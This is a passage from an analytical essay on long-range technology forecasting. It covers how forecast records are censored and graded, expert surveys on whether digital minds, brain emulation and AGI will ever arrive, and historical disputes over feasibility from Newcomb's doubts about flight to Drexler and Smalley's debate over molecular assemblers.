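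It might seem that the *pattern* of arrivals would help. If 37 predictions came true in the first decade, 16 in the second and 7 in the third, the supply appears to be running out. Here are two explanations:

- Only 65 of the technologies are feasible, and each of those has an 8.2% chance of arriving each year. The other 35 will never arrive.
- All 100 are feasible. Of these, 64 have an 8.2% yearly chance, and the remaining 36 are much harder, with a yearly chance of 0.1%.

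Both predict 37, 16 and 7 arrivals, to the nearest whole number. The final success rate is 65% in the first case and 100% in the second if research never stops. Thirty years of perfect records are not enough to distinguish them, because over that period a technology with a mean wait of 1,000 years looks almost exactly like an impossible one.

Censoring also distorts the record on timing, since a scorer can measure the error only for events that have happened. KMWorld's *The Future of the Future* puts the accuracy of TechCast, a forecasting service that surveys experts online, at about three years either way, partly because the technologies that had "arrived" over 15 years had all done so roughly within that margin. A technology that still hadn't arrived ten years after its forecast date would not have been counted.

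The same thing happens in Mullins's figures. Of the RAND panel's 58 forecasts, 39 had not come true by 2018, and nearly all of those had predicted dates no later than 2000. The rest came true an average of 6.3 years early, so the panel looks too cautious if only those are counted. If all 39 eventually come true, most will be at least 18 years late. Counting each as exactly 18 years late changes the average from about six years early to about ten years late, and the true figure would be higher. If some never come true, an average can't be calculated for the full set.

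Forecasters sometimes keep a prediction but move its date. In 2001 Kurzweil expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 he expected this to happen by 2029. The programmer Dan Luu points out in a review of futurists' predictions that over those 15 years the date had moved 18 years later. As with the receding date of the singularity, this could mean that the advance will come late or that it will never come.

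### Choosing the forecasts and marking them

Muehlhauser observes in his 2019 review that most arguments about long-range forecasting are anecdotal. Believers cite prescient forecasts, and skeptics cite embarrassing ones. Examples of both are easy to find because people have made so many predictions.

Luu tried to avoid this by starting from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and grading whatever they had predicted. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86% accuracy, counting 115 correct predictions and 12 "essentially correct" ones out of 147. Luu went through the list they cited and got 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, and Patrick Dixon had the highest score of the futurists Luu could grade, at 10%. Most of Alvin Toffler's and John Naisbitt's predictions were too vague to grade, and most of Jacque Fresco's were too far in the future.

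A gap between 7% and 86% is too large to come from the forecasts alone. How strictly they are judged also matters. A strict judge requires every part of a prediction to be true by its date, while a lenient one accepts something similar a few years later. Someone who cares only about *whether* a prediction comes true can reasonably forgive the delay, but shouldn't accept something merely similar. People also find it hard to judge their own work strictly. The futurist Andy Hines puts the accuracy of his own and his colleagues' forecasts at about 67%, and says that rereading Albright's article was like having cold water splashed in his face.

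A forecaster's success rate depends on how the scorer counts partial successes. The State of AI Report, an annual survey published by an investor, has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Its success rate is 48% if partial successes count for nothing, 57% if they count for half, and 67% if they count in full.

The success rate of forecasts can depend more on how success is defined than on how the forecasts are marked. Mullins counts "flying cars will exist by 2010" as fulfilled, because people had built some, but not "flying cars will be commonplace by 2010". *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* applies a much stricter test to 40 breakthroughs picked by MIT's magazine *Technology Review*, and finds that only four had reached $10 billion in sales after 10 to 15 years. Somebody interested in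 capabilities would also need to know how many of the other 36 worked, which can't be determined from sales.

Luu also graded several people outside the futurist list, and some did far better. Steve Yegge, a programmer with deep knowledge of his industry, scored 50%. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mainly by betting against other people's bold claims. Luu admits choosing this group from memory, which could easily have favoured people with good records. Caplan's score also illustrates Muehlhauser's point that anyone can be accurate by making only easy forecasts. A high success rate on "whether" is impressive only if informed people at the time would have expected many of the events not to happen.

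The two large studies also have a selection problem. Mullins's team could verify only 435 of 761 assessable forecasts, and 152 of those succeeded. The true success rate is therefore between 20%, if all the unverified forecasts failed, and 63%, if they all succeeded. The team also excluded forecasts with no usable date, such as "in the future" or "in the 21st century", which are the kind writers make when they set aside the question of timing. People who name a year may know more about their subject than people who don't, or they may be more reckless.

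Mullins's data also includes no forecasts that something would *not* happen, so it can show how often positive forecasts were right, but not whether sceptics would have done better. A person who had answered "not by 2018" to every expert forecast would have been right about two times in three.

### From decades to thousands of years

All of this evidence comes from forecasts over short periods. The longest forecast in Mullins's sample covered 36 years. *Past speculations of future health technologies* found an average horizon of 11.6 years and a maximum of 33 in 15 studies that forecast health technologies. Most questions in Tetlock's geopolitical tournaments closed within six months.

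A 30-year record can test only forecasts of technologies that are likely to come fairly soon. If a technology has a mean wait of 50 years, there is a 45% chance that it arrives within 30. If the mean wait is 5,000 years, the chance is 0.6%. Of a hundred technologies with that longer wait, probably at most one would arrive in 30 years, so the record would look much the same as if all hundred were impossible. It would take about 3,500 years for half of them to arrive.

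We also can't simply extend the decline in accuracy that Fye and colleagues found. Tetlock and colleagues point out that predictability depends on the kind of process as well as the length of time. Physicists can foresee cosmological events billions of years ahead, but many scholars think that small errors compound in human affairs until long-range forecasts are worthless. For that reason, forecasting *when* people will build something should get harder with distance. The share of technologies that have arrived *at all* can only rise as the years pass, but it may level off well below 100%, and we can't tell where from a few decades of data.

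The record is more useful as evidence about the forecasters. Kahn and Wiener called a hundred innovations "very likely" by 2000, but fewer than half arrived in those 33 years. When people that well informed can be so wrong, there is reason to trust them somewhat less even when they say something is certain to arrive eventually. How much less depends on how many of the missing innovations were merely late.

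Grading the old lists again would be a fairly easy way to find out whether failed forecasts were wrong or only late. Albright's judges found that about 55 of the hundred innovations had not arrived by the 2000 deadline. A new panel could apply the same standard to those 55 in 2033, after another 33 years. If 30 had arrived, that would support the view that forecasters tend to be right about what is coming and wrong about the date. If only three had, most of the 55 would be either very late or never coming, and a forecaster who still expected them to arrive would need a reason other than the record.

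## What experts answer when asked "ever" as well as "when"

Premise 5 of the argument for bracketing timelines is that people who disagree about the date still agree that the technology is possible and will come. This is a claim about what people believe now, so researchers can check it by asking people. Most expert surveys don't help, because experts are asked only for a date, or for the chance of arrival by a date, and someone who expects a technology in the year 3000 then looks much like someone who expects it never to arrive. In a few recent surveys, experts were asked separately whether the technology is possible or could answer "never".

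### Digital minds

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. They asked separately how likely it was that such minds are possible in principle, that anyone will ever create one, and that one will exist by each of several years. They asked respondents to count only minds with a capacity for welfare at least roughly as high as a typical human's.

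The median answers were 90% for "possible", 73% for "ever", 50% for creation by 2050 and 65% for creation by 2100. Only eight of the 66 people who answered the second question thought creation less likely than not. The drop from "possible" to "ever" is therefore 17 percentage points. The means, which were 86.4% for "possible", 70.7% for "ever" and 62.6% for "by 2100", are more useful for seeing where the doubt lies, because they can be subtracted from one another. The average respondent divided the possibilities roughly like this:

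- Digital minds are impossible: 13.6%
- They are possible, but nobody ever creates one: 15.7%
- Somebody creates the first one after 2100: 8.1%
- Somebody creates the first one by 2100: 62.6%

If digital minds are possible, these respondents gave premises 2 to 4 together a chance of about 82%. If nobody has created a digital mind by 2100, their answers imply only a 22% chance that anyone ever will (8.1 of the remaining 37.4 percentage points). Bostrom's question about 10,000 years is meant to make "never" harder to say, but these respondents thought "possible but never" almost twice as likely as "after 2100". Some may not have thought hard about the later dates. At least one chose a figure for 2100 by slightly lowering the figure for "ever".

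Their reasons for doubt cover all the premises after the first. Some thought digital minds would be difficult to make, or that the work might not be on the path to more capable AI. Others thought people might decide against making them, perhaps to avoid having obligations to them, or that a technological setback or an existential catastrophe might come first. When explaining their dates, they mentioned catastrophe far more often than any other barrier. One explanation amounts to a falling hazard rate: within about 50 years people may have overcome nearly all the barriers they can, so the probability of digital minds rises until then and later levels off.

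### The chance of "never"

Caviola and Saad recruited through research groups and professional contacts, and they warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) took more precautions against this bias in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In May 2024 they wrote to randomly selected researchers who had published at leading AI venues, offering $50 and saying only that the survey was related to AI. The invitation reached 9,407 people, of whom 582 (6.2%) took part. The team also surveyed a representative sample of 825 American adults.

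Both groups estimated how likely it was that "an AI system with subjective experience will never exist". The median was 10% among the AI researchers and 25% among the public. The researchers disagreed widely. At least a quarter of them gave 1% or less, and at least a quarter gave 50% or more. The high estimates raised their mean to 29%.

Some of the researchers also estimated the chance of arrival by given years. Their medians were 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100, and their mean for 2100 was 61%. The mean for "never" was 29%, which leaves 71% for "ever" and only about ten points for arrival after 2100. That ten-point gap is close to the one Caviola and Saad found, and the mean for "ever" is almost identical to theirs. The agreement is some reassurance about the smaller sample, although Dreksler and colleagues, unlike Caviola and Saad, asked only about AI systems and set no minimum capacity for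 welfare.

The other researchers had to name the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, with no option to answer "never". Their median year for 90% was 2100, while the first group gave a 70% chance by that year. Anyone who puts the chance of "never" above 10% can't honestly name a year for 90%, but nearly everyone whose answers the team analysed did name one. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that the missing option may have made these forecasts too early. They also excluded years from 9999 onwards, some of which may have been attempts to say "never".

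### Copying a brain

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed neuroscientists about a more specific capability. Between August and October 2024, 33 researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory replied (a 12% response rate), as did 279 who had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference (7%). About a quarter of those who began the survey didn't finish it. The invitation mentioned the neuroscience of memory but not the more speculative questions.

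One of those questions was whether an animal's brain, successfully preserved with chemical fixatives and deep cooling, would "retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median answer was 41%, but this reflects few respondents' opinions well, because the answers peaked near 10% and 75%.

The team then asked about whole brain emulation, a digital copy of a brain that responds just as the original would. Respondents gave a median probability of 40% that someone could in theory make an emulation with the original animal's long-term memories from a structural map of its brain and recordings from other members of its species. The median rose to 62% if recordings from the same animal were available.

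For dates, respondents chose from a list of years from 2025 to 2200, followed by "Never". The median respondent was 10% confident of a human emulation by 2075, 50% confident by 2125 and 90% confident by 2200. About one in ten gave human emulation less than a 10% chance of ever being achievable.

A 62% chance that emulation is possible in theory seems inconsistent with a 90% chance that it will exist by 2200. The two medians may come from different respondents, though, and a future team might use information that the first question left out. The list of years probably also contributed to the mismatch. Respondents had to choose the closest year available, so a neuroscientist who expected to reach 90% confidence only in 2600 should also have chosen 2200. That answer therefore means "2200 or any later year" and is weak evidence about timing.

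### Surveys that leave no room for "never"

In 2012 and 2013, the philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked 170 people by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, and let them answer "never". Two people chose "never" for a 10% chance, seven for 50% and 28 for 90%. Those 28 thought they would never be 90% sure of human-level AI, but not all of them thought it would never come. Only seven people, or 4%, thought it less likely than not. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their average dates. If those answers were counted as later than every named year, the middle answer for a 90% chance would move 14 places later in the ranking of answers by date.

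The largest survey of AI researchers had no box for "never". Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Each person asked about a milestone gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and the team fitted a gamma distribution to them. The resulting curve always rises to 100% eventually, even if the researcher believed that the chance would climb to 60% and stay there. Averaging these curves gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but the average doesn't show how many researchers doubted that this would ever happen.

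The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives more recent figures. In April and May 2026 the institute asked its panel how likely it was that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms highly skilled professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert said 80%. Assuming this would happen, the experts then gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

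People who quote only the year 2050 leave out that assumption. Multiplying by 80% gives a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. The other 20% combines "after 2100", "never", and the possibility that the panel never agrees on whether AGI has arrived.

Surveys about quantum computers cover much shorter periods. For *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani asked 26 experts about a machine able to break the encryption that now protects most digital communication. According to *Breaking Bitcoin Encryption Now 49% Likely Within 10 Years*, the experts put the chance of such a machine within ten years at between 28% and 49% on average, and half of them said roughly 50% or more. The average is a range because each expert picks a range of likelihood for each of several periods, from 5 to 30 years (Mosca and Piani, *Quantum Threat Timeline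 Report 2024*). The higher figure averages the tops of those ranges. In the 2024 edition, the figures were 19% and 34%.

Mosca and Piani (2024), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023*, tell managers to treat the threat as more a matter of "when" than "if", because there is no known fundamental barrier. This is their own reading of the physics. It may well be right, but the experts' answers about the next 30 years can't confirm it. The Global Risk Institute, which publishes the reports, includes a declaration that Mosca and Piani's company, evolutionQ, sells products that protect against quantum attacks.

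### The answers side by side

A dash in this table means there is no figure. The figures for automation and quantum computers are averages across respondents, and the others are medians.

| Capability | Respondents | Possible | Ever | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | 67 experts from several fields | 90% | 73% | 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050, 65% by 2100 |
| AI with subjective experience | 582 AI researchers | – | 90% | 25% by 2034, 70% by 2100 |
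| AI with subjective experience | 825 American adults | – | 75% | 30% by 2034, 60% by 2100 |
| Emulation of a brain, with its memories | 312 neuroscientists | 40% or 62%, depending on the recordings | – | For a human brain, 50% by 2125, 90% by 2200 or later |
| AI that can do every task | 1,714 AI researchers | – | – | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| AI that can do every occupation | 774 AI researchers | – | – | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
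| AGI, as judged by a panel | The panel's AI experts | – | – | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2050 |
| Quantum computer that breaks encryption | 26 experts | – | – | 28% to 49% within ten years |

Only the digital minds survey has a figure in all three columns. Its 17-point drop from "possible" to "ever" therefore applies to one technology and one group of people, and it would be risky to assume a similar drop for brain emulation or quantum computers.

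### Do people disagree more about dates?

If experts disagreed only about dates, their answers on "possible" and on "ever" should each cluster tightly, while their dates should be spread out. Caviola and Saad's respondents partly fit this pattern. The middle half of their answers spanned 17 percentage points for "possible" and 20 for "ever". Some of this clustering is unavoidable, because answers near 90% have little room to spread upwards.

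The AI researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues don't fit this pattern. The middle half of their probability estimates ran from 5% to 60% for arrival by 2034, from 30% to 95% for arrival by 2100, and from 1% to 50% for "never". These ranges are 55, 65 and 49 points wide, so the researchers disagreed almost as much about whether such an AI will ever exist as about when. The neuroscientists' answers had two peaks, which shows that they were divided about whether the other capability is possible at all. Premise 5 is therefore false for these two capabilities, or at least a writer can't take it for granted.

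A better test would compare each person's answers to the two questions. If people who give later dates also tend to give a higher chance of "never", disagreement about when is connected to disagreement about whether, as the earlier arithmetic on extinction suggests it should be. If the answers are unrelated, people who disagree about dates may still agree about whether the technology will arrive. Group medians can't settle this, but Dreksler and colleagues plan to release individual answers, which could.

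People may also overestimate how many others agree with them. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked respondents to guess what other participants would say about decoding memories from a preserved brain. The guesses closely followed each person's own answer, with a correlation of 0.76, even though the group was split. A prominent 2016 review had claimed a "clear consensus" that memories are stored in specific assemblies of synapses, the connections between neurons. When the team asked about a similar claim, 70.5% agreed, but there was no consensus on which physical details matter. A writer who says everyone accepts that a technology will eventually arrive may be making the same mistake.

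### Who replies

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey were among the hundred most cited authors in AI. Researchers who specialised in building general intelligence were the most eager to reply, and people rarely choose that career if they think the goal is unreachable.

When the response rate is low, one side can be heavily overrepresented in the replies. Suppose half the researchers in a field believe a technology will come and half doubt it, and 9% of the believers reply but only 3% of the doubters. The overall response rate is then 6%, about what Dreksler and colleagues achieved, and 75% of the replies come from believers. Dreksler and colleagues hid the topic, which makes such a large difference in response rates less likely, though people with no interest in surveys about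 AI could still have unusual views.

The answers also depend on which experts are asked. Among Caviola and Saad's respondents, the median estimate of the chance of a digital mind by 2040 was 50.5% for people who study digital minds, 35% for philosophers and other academics, and 15% for professional forecasters. The forecasters' figure comes from only seven people, so it could easily have been different.

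### One capability, two dates

Grace and colleagues asked researchers about the same event, or nearly the same, in two ways. They asked some when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do so for every *occupation*. The average forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, though the dates should be close because occupations are made up of tasks. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

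The team can't fully explain this difference. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had considered four particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, and tried to think of one that machines would take over last. Concrete examples may have made the difficulties easier to imagine. A second change of wording made a large difference too. Researchers who named a year for each probability gave "every task" a 50% chance within 17 years, while those who gave a probability for each year reached 50% at 34 years.

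These shifts are a good reason to distrust the dates, which supports writers who leave them out. But answers about "ever" might be just as sensitive to wording. Caviola and Saad asked whether digital minds would ever be created, while Dreksler and colleagues asked whether an AI with subjective experience would never exist. The medians for "ever" were 73% and 90%. Neither team tried both wordings on comparable groups, so nobody knows how much of that difference comes from the wording.

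Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that scientific activity "continues without major negative disruption", so the answers to it take premise 4 for granted. For a forecast of 2047, the effect may be small. If the yearly chance that research ends for good is 0.18%, the figure derived from Ord's estimate, dropping the assumption lowers a 50% chance to about 48%. But a temporary disruption can also delay a technology. In a survey described by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The assumption matters much more for "ever", because it rules out extinction and every lasting ban.

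### Agreement with a single source

Agreement among respondents can be weak evidence even when a survey is representative and its question is neutral. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared forecasts of AI progress with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, had expected slower progress than occurred, as had the public and, to a lesser extent, AI experts. Asking more people from any of these groups would have made the average more precise without correcting the error, because most of them were wrong in the same direction.

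Something similar could be true of the 90% median for digital minds. Many of Caviola and Saad's respondents argued that such minds are possible because subjective experience depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. The doubters mostly questioned that claim. If 60 people each give digital minds a 90% chance of being possible because each is 90% sure of that claim, all 60 answers rest on one argument and lose their support if it is wrong.

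## Cases in which possibility itself was disputed

Surveys can show how many experts doubt that a technology is possible, but not how often such doubts turn out to be right. Optimists often answer doubters by citing eminent scientists who called something impossible shortly before somebody did it. Simon Newcomb on flight and Ernest Rutherford on atomic energy are common examples, and people often quote both without their caveats.

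### Newcomb and the new metal

The American astronomer Simon Newcomb, in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), declined to answer yes or no. He noted that doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square metre of wing must support twice the weight. Animals seemed to confirm the problem, since most fliers are insects and the condor, the largest he named, weighs much less than a man. He concluded that the first successful flyer would be "the handiwork of a watchmaker" and carry nothing heavier than an insect, and that a machine for even one man would need a new force or a new metal. He suggested a metal so light and rigid that a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick would weigh no more than a ton and be as stiff as a board.

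The scaling law is correct, but it doesn't set a maximum size alone. Lift rises with the square of speed, so a machine with twice the weight on each square metre of wing can still fly if it goes 41% faster. That takes about 41% more power per kilogram, so the limit depends on how light engines are for their power, and petrol engines were improving quickly. An aluminium sheet of Newcomb's dimensions would weigh 1.08 tonnes, very nearly light enough, but it would be far too floppy. The Wright brothers got stiffness from the shape of the structure instead, bracing two cloth-covered wings with wooden struts and wire.

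The line most often held against Newcomb comes from another article. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quotes him as denying that any combination of "known substances, known forms of machines, and known forms of force" could make a practicable machine for flying long distances. His denial was limited to what was then known. In October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights' first powered flights, he asked how a pilot could stop an aeroplane without wrecking it, since it stays up only because it is moving, in a passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024). But according to Today in Science History, he wrote in the same article that the twentieth century would quite likely find natural forces that let people fly between continents much faster than a bird.

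Newcomb expected human flight and got the century right, but he wrongly thought it would take new physics, when a better engine and a braced wing were enough. He also doubted that flying would be useful. He thought that someone flying from Boston would hardly reach New York faster or more cheaply than by train, and that any engine failure would be fatal.

His article makes a good objection to an argument optimists still use, that nothing is impossible because we have seen so many wonders. The great inventions of the nineteenth century, such as the railway and the telegraph, were not the ones people had dreamed of for centuries. Some long-sought goals turn out to be impossible. Mathematicians proved, for example, that nobody can square the circle with the traditional tools. His own example, flight, turned out to be possible, but the success of the telegraph was still poor evidence that it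 would be.

### What Rutherford called moonshine

Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, spoke to the British Association in September 1933. His colleagues John Cockcroft and E. T. S. Walton had recently split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them, and newspapers were promising limitless energy. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes Rutherford as saying that anyone who thought we could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. The version in *The Times*, reproduced in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), lacks this qualification and dismisses anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms. A cable printed in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian as *Splitting the Atom* (1933) went further and reported that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine.

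He was right about the method under discussion. Each split lithium nucleus releases about 17 million electronvolts, but only about one proton in a hundred million splits a nucleus. With protons accelerated to one million electronvolts, the experimenters put in about six million times as much energy as they got out. The American physicist Ernest Lawrence called this "purely a matter of marksmanship" and planned to keep working to increase the share of protons that hit a nucleus.

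Nuclear power instead relies on neutrons, which have no electric charge and so aren't repelled by nuclei. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, it releases more neutrons, which can split other nuclei without an accelerator. Lev Landau, a Soviet theorist, saw in 1934 that a reaction of this kind would be enough to produce nuclear power, though nobody knew of one. In January 1936, Rutherford himself said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if somebody could produce them with little energy. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the first evidence of uranium fission in December 1938.

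Rutherford may also have believed more was possible than he said. According to Backreaction, the historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford deliberately played down the prospect because he feared what a new weapon would do in the next war. Around 1930, Rutherford had told the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that experiments on nuclei might one day matter to the country's defence. Badash and colleagues find it hard to tell whether this was idle chatter. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford's famous denial is weak evidence of what he thought was possible.

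Some of Rutherford's contemporaries predicted the opposite and left the date open. In 1922 the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote that people would inevitably control atomic energy, perhaps soon or after a century. The first reactor ran twenty years later. Vernadsky knew from radioactivity that the energy was there, but did not know how to release it. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane also expected success, but wrongly thought people would travel to the Moon first.

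### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, hedged much less than Newcomb or Rutherford. He disputed the molecular assembler, Drexler's proposed machine for building things by holding reactive molecules in position so that they bond where a designer wants. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, 2001), he asked how soon we would see Drexler's tiny robots and answered "never".

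Smalley gave two objections to assemblers, and Finney (2001), in *Re*, copied them out for a mailing list. The first is the "fat fingers" problem. A chemical bond is sensitive to all the atoms around it, so an assembler that inserts one atom must also control its neighbours, and Smalley assumed that each would need its own manipulator arm. The arms are themselves made of atoms, and the reaction takes place in a space about a nanometre across, so there isn't room for them all. The second is the "sticky fingers" problem. An atom will often bond to the arm that carries it, so the arm can't release it in the right place.

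Drexler replied in an open letter that Smalley was attacking a straw man. He said his assemblers would position whole molecules and would not need a finger for every atom. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that make proteins in cells, also work without such fingers. The letter became the first of four between the two men, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

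Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked where the assembler would get its enzymes and how it would replace damaged ones. Enzymes work only in water, he wrote, and living things can't make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. He argued that an assembler that depended on water could make few of the products of modern technology, while a dry one would need chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". He overstated enzymes' need for water, because Alexander Klibanov and other chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with almost no water. But it was fair to ask what chemistry Drexler had in mind.

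Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Small machines would bring the reactants together on conveyors and hold them in the right position, away from anything else they might react with. He expected well-chosen reactants to allow about a million operations a second, with the reliability of a computer's switches. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers could change the conditions or make something else. He thought people would develop such factories in stages, beginning with molecular machines that assemble themselves in solution.

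Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would certainly cause a reaction, but usually not the one you want, just as you can't make two people fall in love by pushing them together. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably this way. To do better, he argued, the arm would need something much like an enzyme at its tip, and therefore a liquid around it. He ended by accusing Drexler and his associates of scaring children with stories of self-copying robots.

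By then Smalley's claim had changed. He had first argued that every atom near a reaction needs its own arm, which would make any reaction of this kind impossible. He now argued that only a few such reactions work, in which case assemblers may be possible but unable to make much. The later claim is much easier to believe, but it doesn't justify saying that assemblers will never be built.

Freitas and Merkle, who support Drexler, disputed the earlier claim. They pointed out that many reactions involve only two reactants, one fixed to a surface and the other carried by a single tip, and that experimenters had already performed one such reaction. If placing small molecules proved too hard, chemists could make parts of 10 to 100 atoms by ordinary methods and leave only the assembly to machines. They added that a proof of impossibility has to cover every design, including those nobody has thought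 of yet. Smalley's argument about fingers applied only to designs that use them. Their arguments don't settle his question about the length of the list, which only experiments can answer.

### Four carbon atoms in a row

The best evidence so far comes from a Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, report experiments at 4 degrees above absolute zero. They stood molecules upright on one surface, each with a pair of carbon atoms at its tip under a protective iodine atom, and held a flat silicon chip above them. The procedure had five steps:

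1. Voltage pulses knock two hydrogen atoms off the chip, which leaves two reactive sites.
2. A higher voltage removes the iodine from one of the molecules and exposes its carbon pair.
3. The operators line the molecule up with the sites and set the voltage to zero, so that only mechanical force acts.
4. They bring the surfaces together and apart repeatedly, going 50 trillionths of a metre closer each time.
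5. The carbon bonds to the silicon and, as the surfaces separate, breaks away from the molecule that carried it.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts (93%). The team wrote an X with nine carbon pairs and also added a second pair to one already in place, making a chain of four carbon atoms. The last step in building two such chains side by side worked in 27 of 32 attempts (84%).

That is strong evidence against the sticky fingers problem as Smalley first stated it. The team calculated that the bond that had to break was almost exactly as strong as the new one that had to hold, so they had little theoretical reason to expect the carbon to come off in the right place, but it nearly always did. They also found that careful preparation of the site mattered as much as the choice of tool, since the same carbon pairs had ended up in many different arrangements on bare silicon.

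Smalley's "very short list" has held up better. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* describes related experiments in which the company's tools removed single hydrogen and silicon atoms, and one tool succeeded in all 163 attempts. The experiments cover only a handful of operations, and the tools don't yet reload themselves. Biostasis is a newsletter for people interested in cryonics, who hope such tools will one day repair frozen bodies, but *Mechanosynthesis* says the experiments "do not constitute a molecular assembler". All the results come from one company, whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle.

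Reliability also needs to improve a great deal. Multiplying the success rates of the four steps that make the two chains gives a 70% chance of getting all eight carbon atoms right. At 93% a step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is about 0.1%. To have an even chance of completing a million steps, a tool could fail no more than about once in 1.4 million operations, unless something finds and corrects the mistakes. The same microscope can inspect each result, and automation may help with the rest. In September 2026, AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* reported that Oak Ridge National Laboratory had developed an AI system to manipulate individual molecules.

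Freitas and Merkle suggested in 2004 that the first assembler might arrive between 2015 and 2019. The first automatic machine that could copy itself from blocks had come 45 years after the first hand-operated one, so they added 45 years to 1970 and 1974, when biologists had put together a living amoeba from the parts of others. Nothing in chemistry or engineering makes 45 years the right interval, and the forecast failed. The claim that mechanical force can direct chemical reactions has since gained a lot of support, so writers were wise to argue for possibility but should not have added a date.

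### The starship that scoops up its fuel

Believers in a technology can also be wrong about what physics allows. In 1960 the American physicist Robert Bussard proposed a starship that carries no fuel. A huge magnetic field would gather the thin hydrogen between the stars, a reactor would fuse it into helium, and the exhaust would push the ship forward. The rocket equation, which is why Armstrong and Sandberg's probes need so much fuel, would not apply, and in principle the ship could keep accelerating until it was close to the speed of light.

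The basic calculation looks good. Seen from the ship, hydrogen arrives at the ship's own speed *v* and leaves at a higher speed *u*. If the ship takes in *m* kilograms a second, the thrust is *m*(*u* − *v*). Fusion turns about 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass into energy, so if nothing is wasted and the speeds are well below that of light (*c*),

*u*² = *v*² + 0.014*c*².

When the ship is moving at a tenth of the speed of light, its exhaust speed *u* is about 15.5% of light speed. To accelerate at the strength of Earth's gravity, a ship of 1,000 tonnes would need about 0.6 kg of hydrogen a second. With one atom in each cubic centimetre of space, the scoop would have to be nearly 4,000 km across. But a magnetic field that size wouldn't weigh anything, and Bussard's design violated no law of nature.

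The problem is the reactor, because ordinary hydrogen fuses so slowly that a proton at the Sun's centre takes billions of years on average to fuse. A reactor with the same power density as the Sun's centre would have to hold about 200 trillion tonnes of gas to drive this 1,000-tonne ship. In 1978 Thomas Heppenheimer calculated that hydrogen compressed enough to fuse in such an engine would radiate away about a billion times more energy than it produced. Daniel Whitmire had suggested in 1975 that the ship could use carbon as a catalyst, as hot stars do. This would speed up the fusion enormously but require a reactor far beyond anything engineers can build.

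If the scoop brings the gas to rest relative to the ship and wastes the energy of the gas's motion, neither the exhaust nor the ship can exceed about 12% of the speed of light. Robert Zubrin and Dana Andrews found that a large magnetic field in space would work better as a brake than as a scoop. More recently, Peter Schattschneider and Albert Jackson calculated that one version of the scoop would need a magnet about 150 million kilometres long, roughly the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

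None of this rules out interstellar travel, because a probe can carry its fuel. But in the 1960s, anyone forecasting near-light-speed travel from Bussard's design could cite a published calculation by a serious physicist, and others took years to work out what was wrong.

### Noise in quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. Almost any contact with the surroundings disturbs a qubit. If each operation has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, a calculation of 1,000 operations has only a 37% chance of finishing without an error, and useful calculations can take billions. Several physicists concluded in the mid-1990s that large quantum computers would never work.

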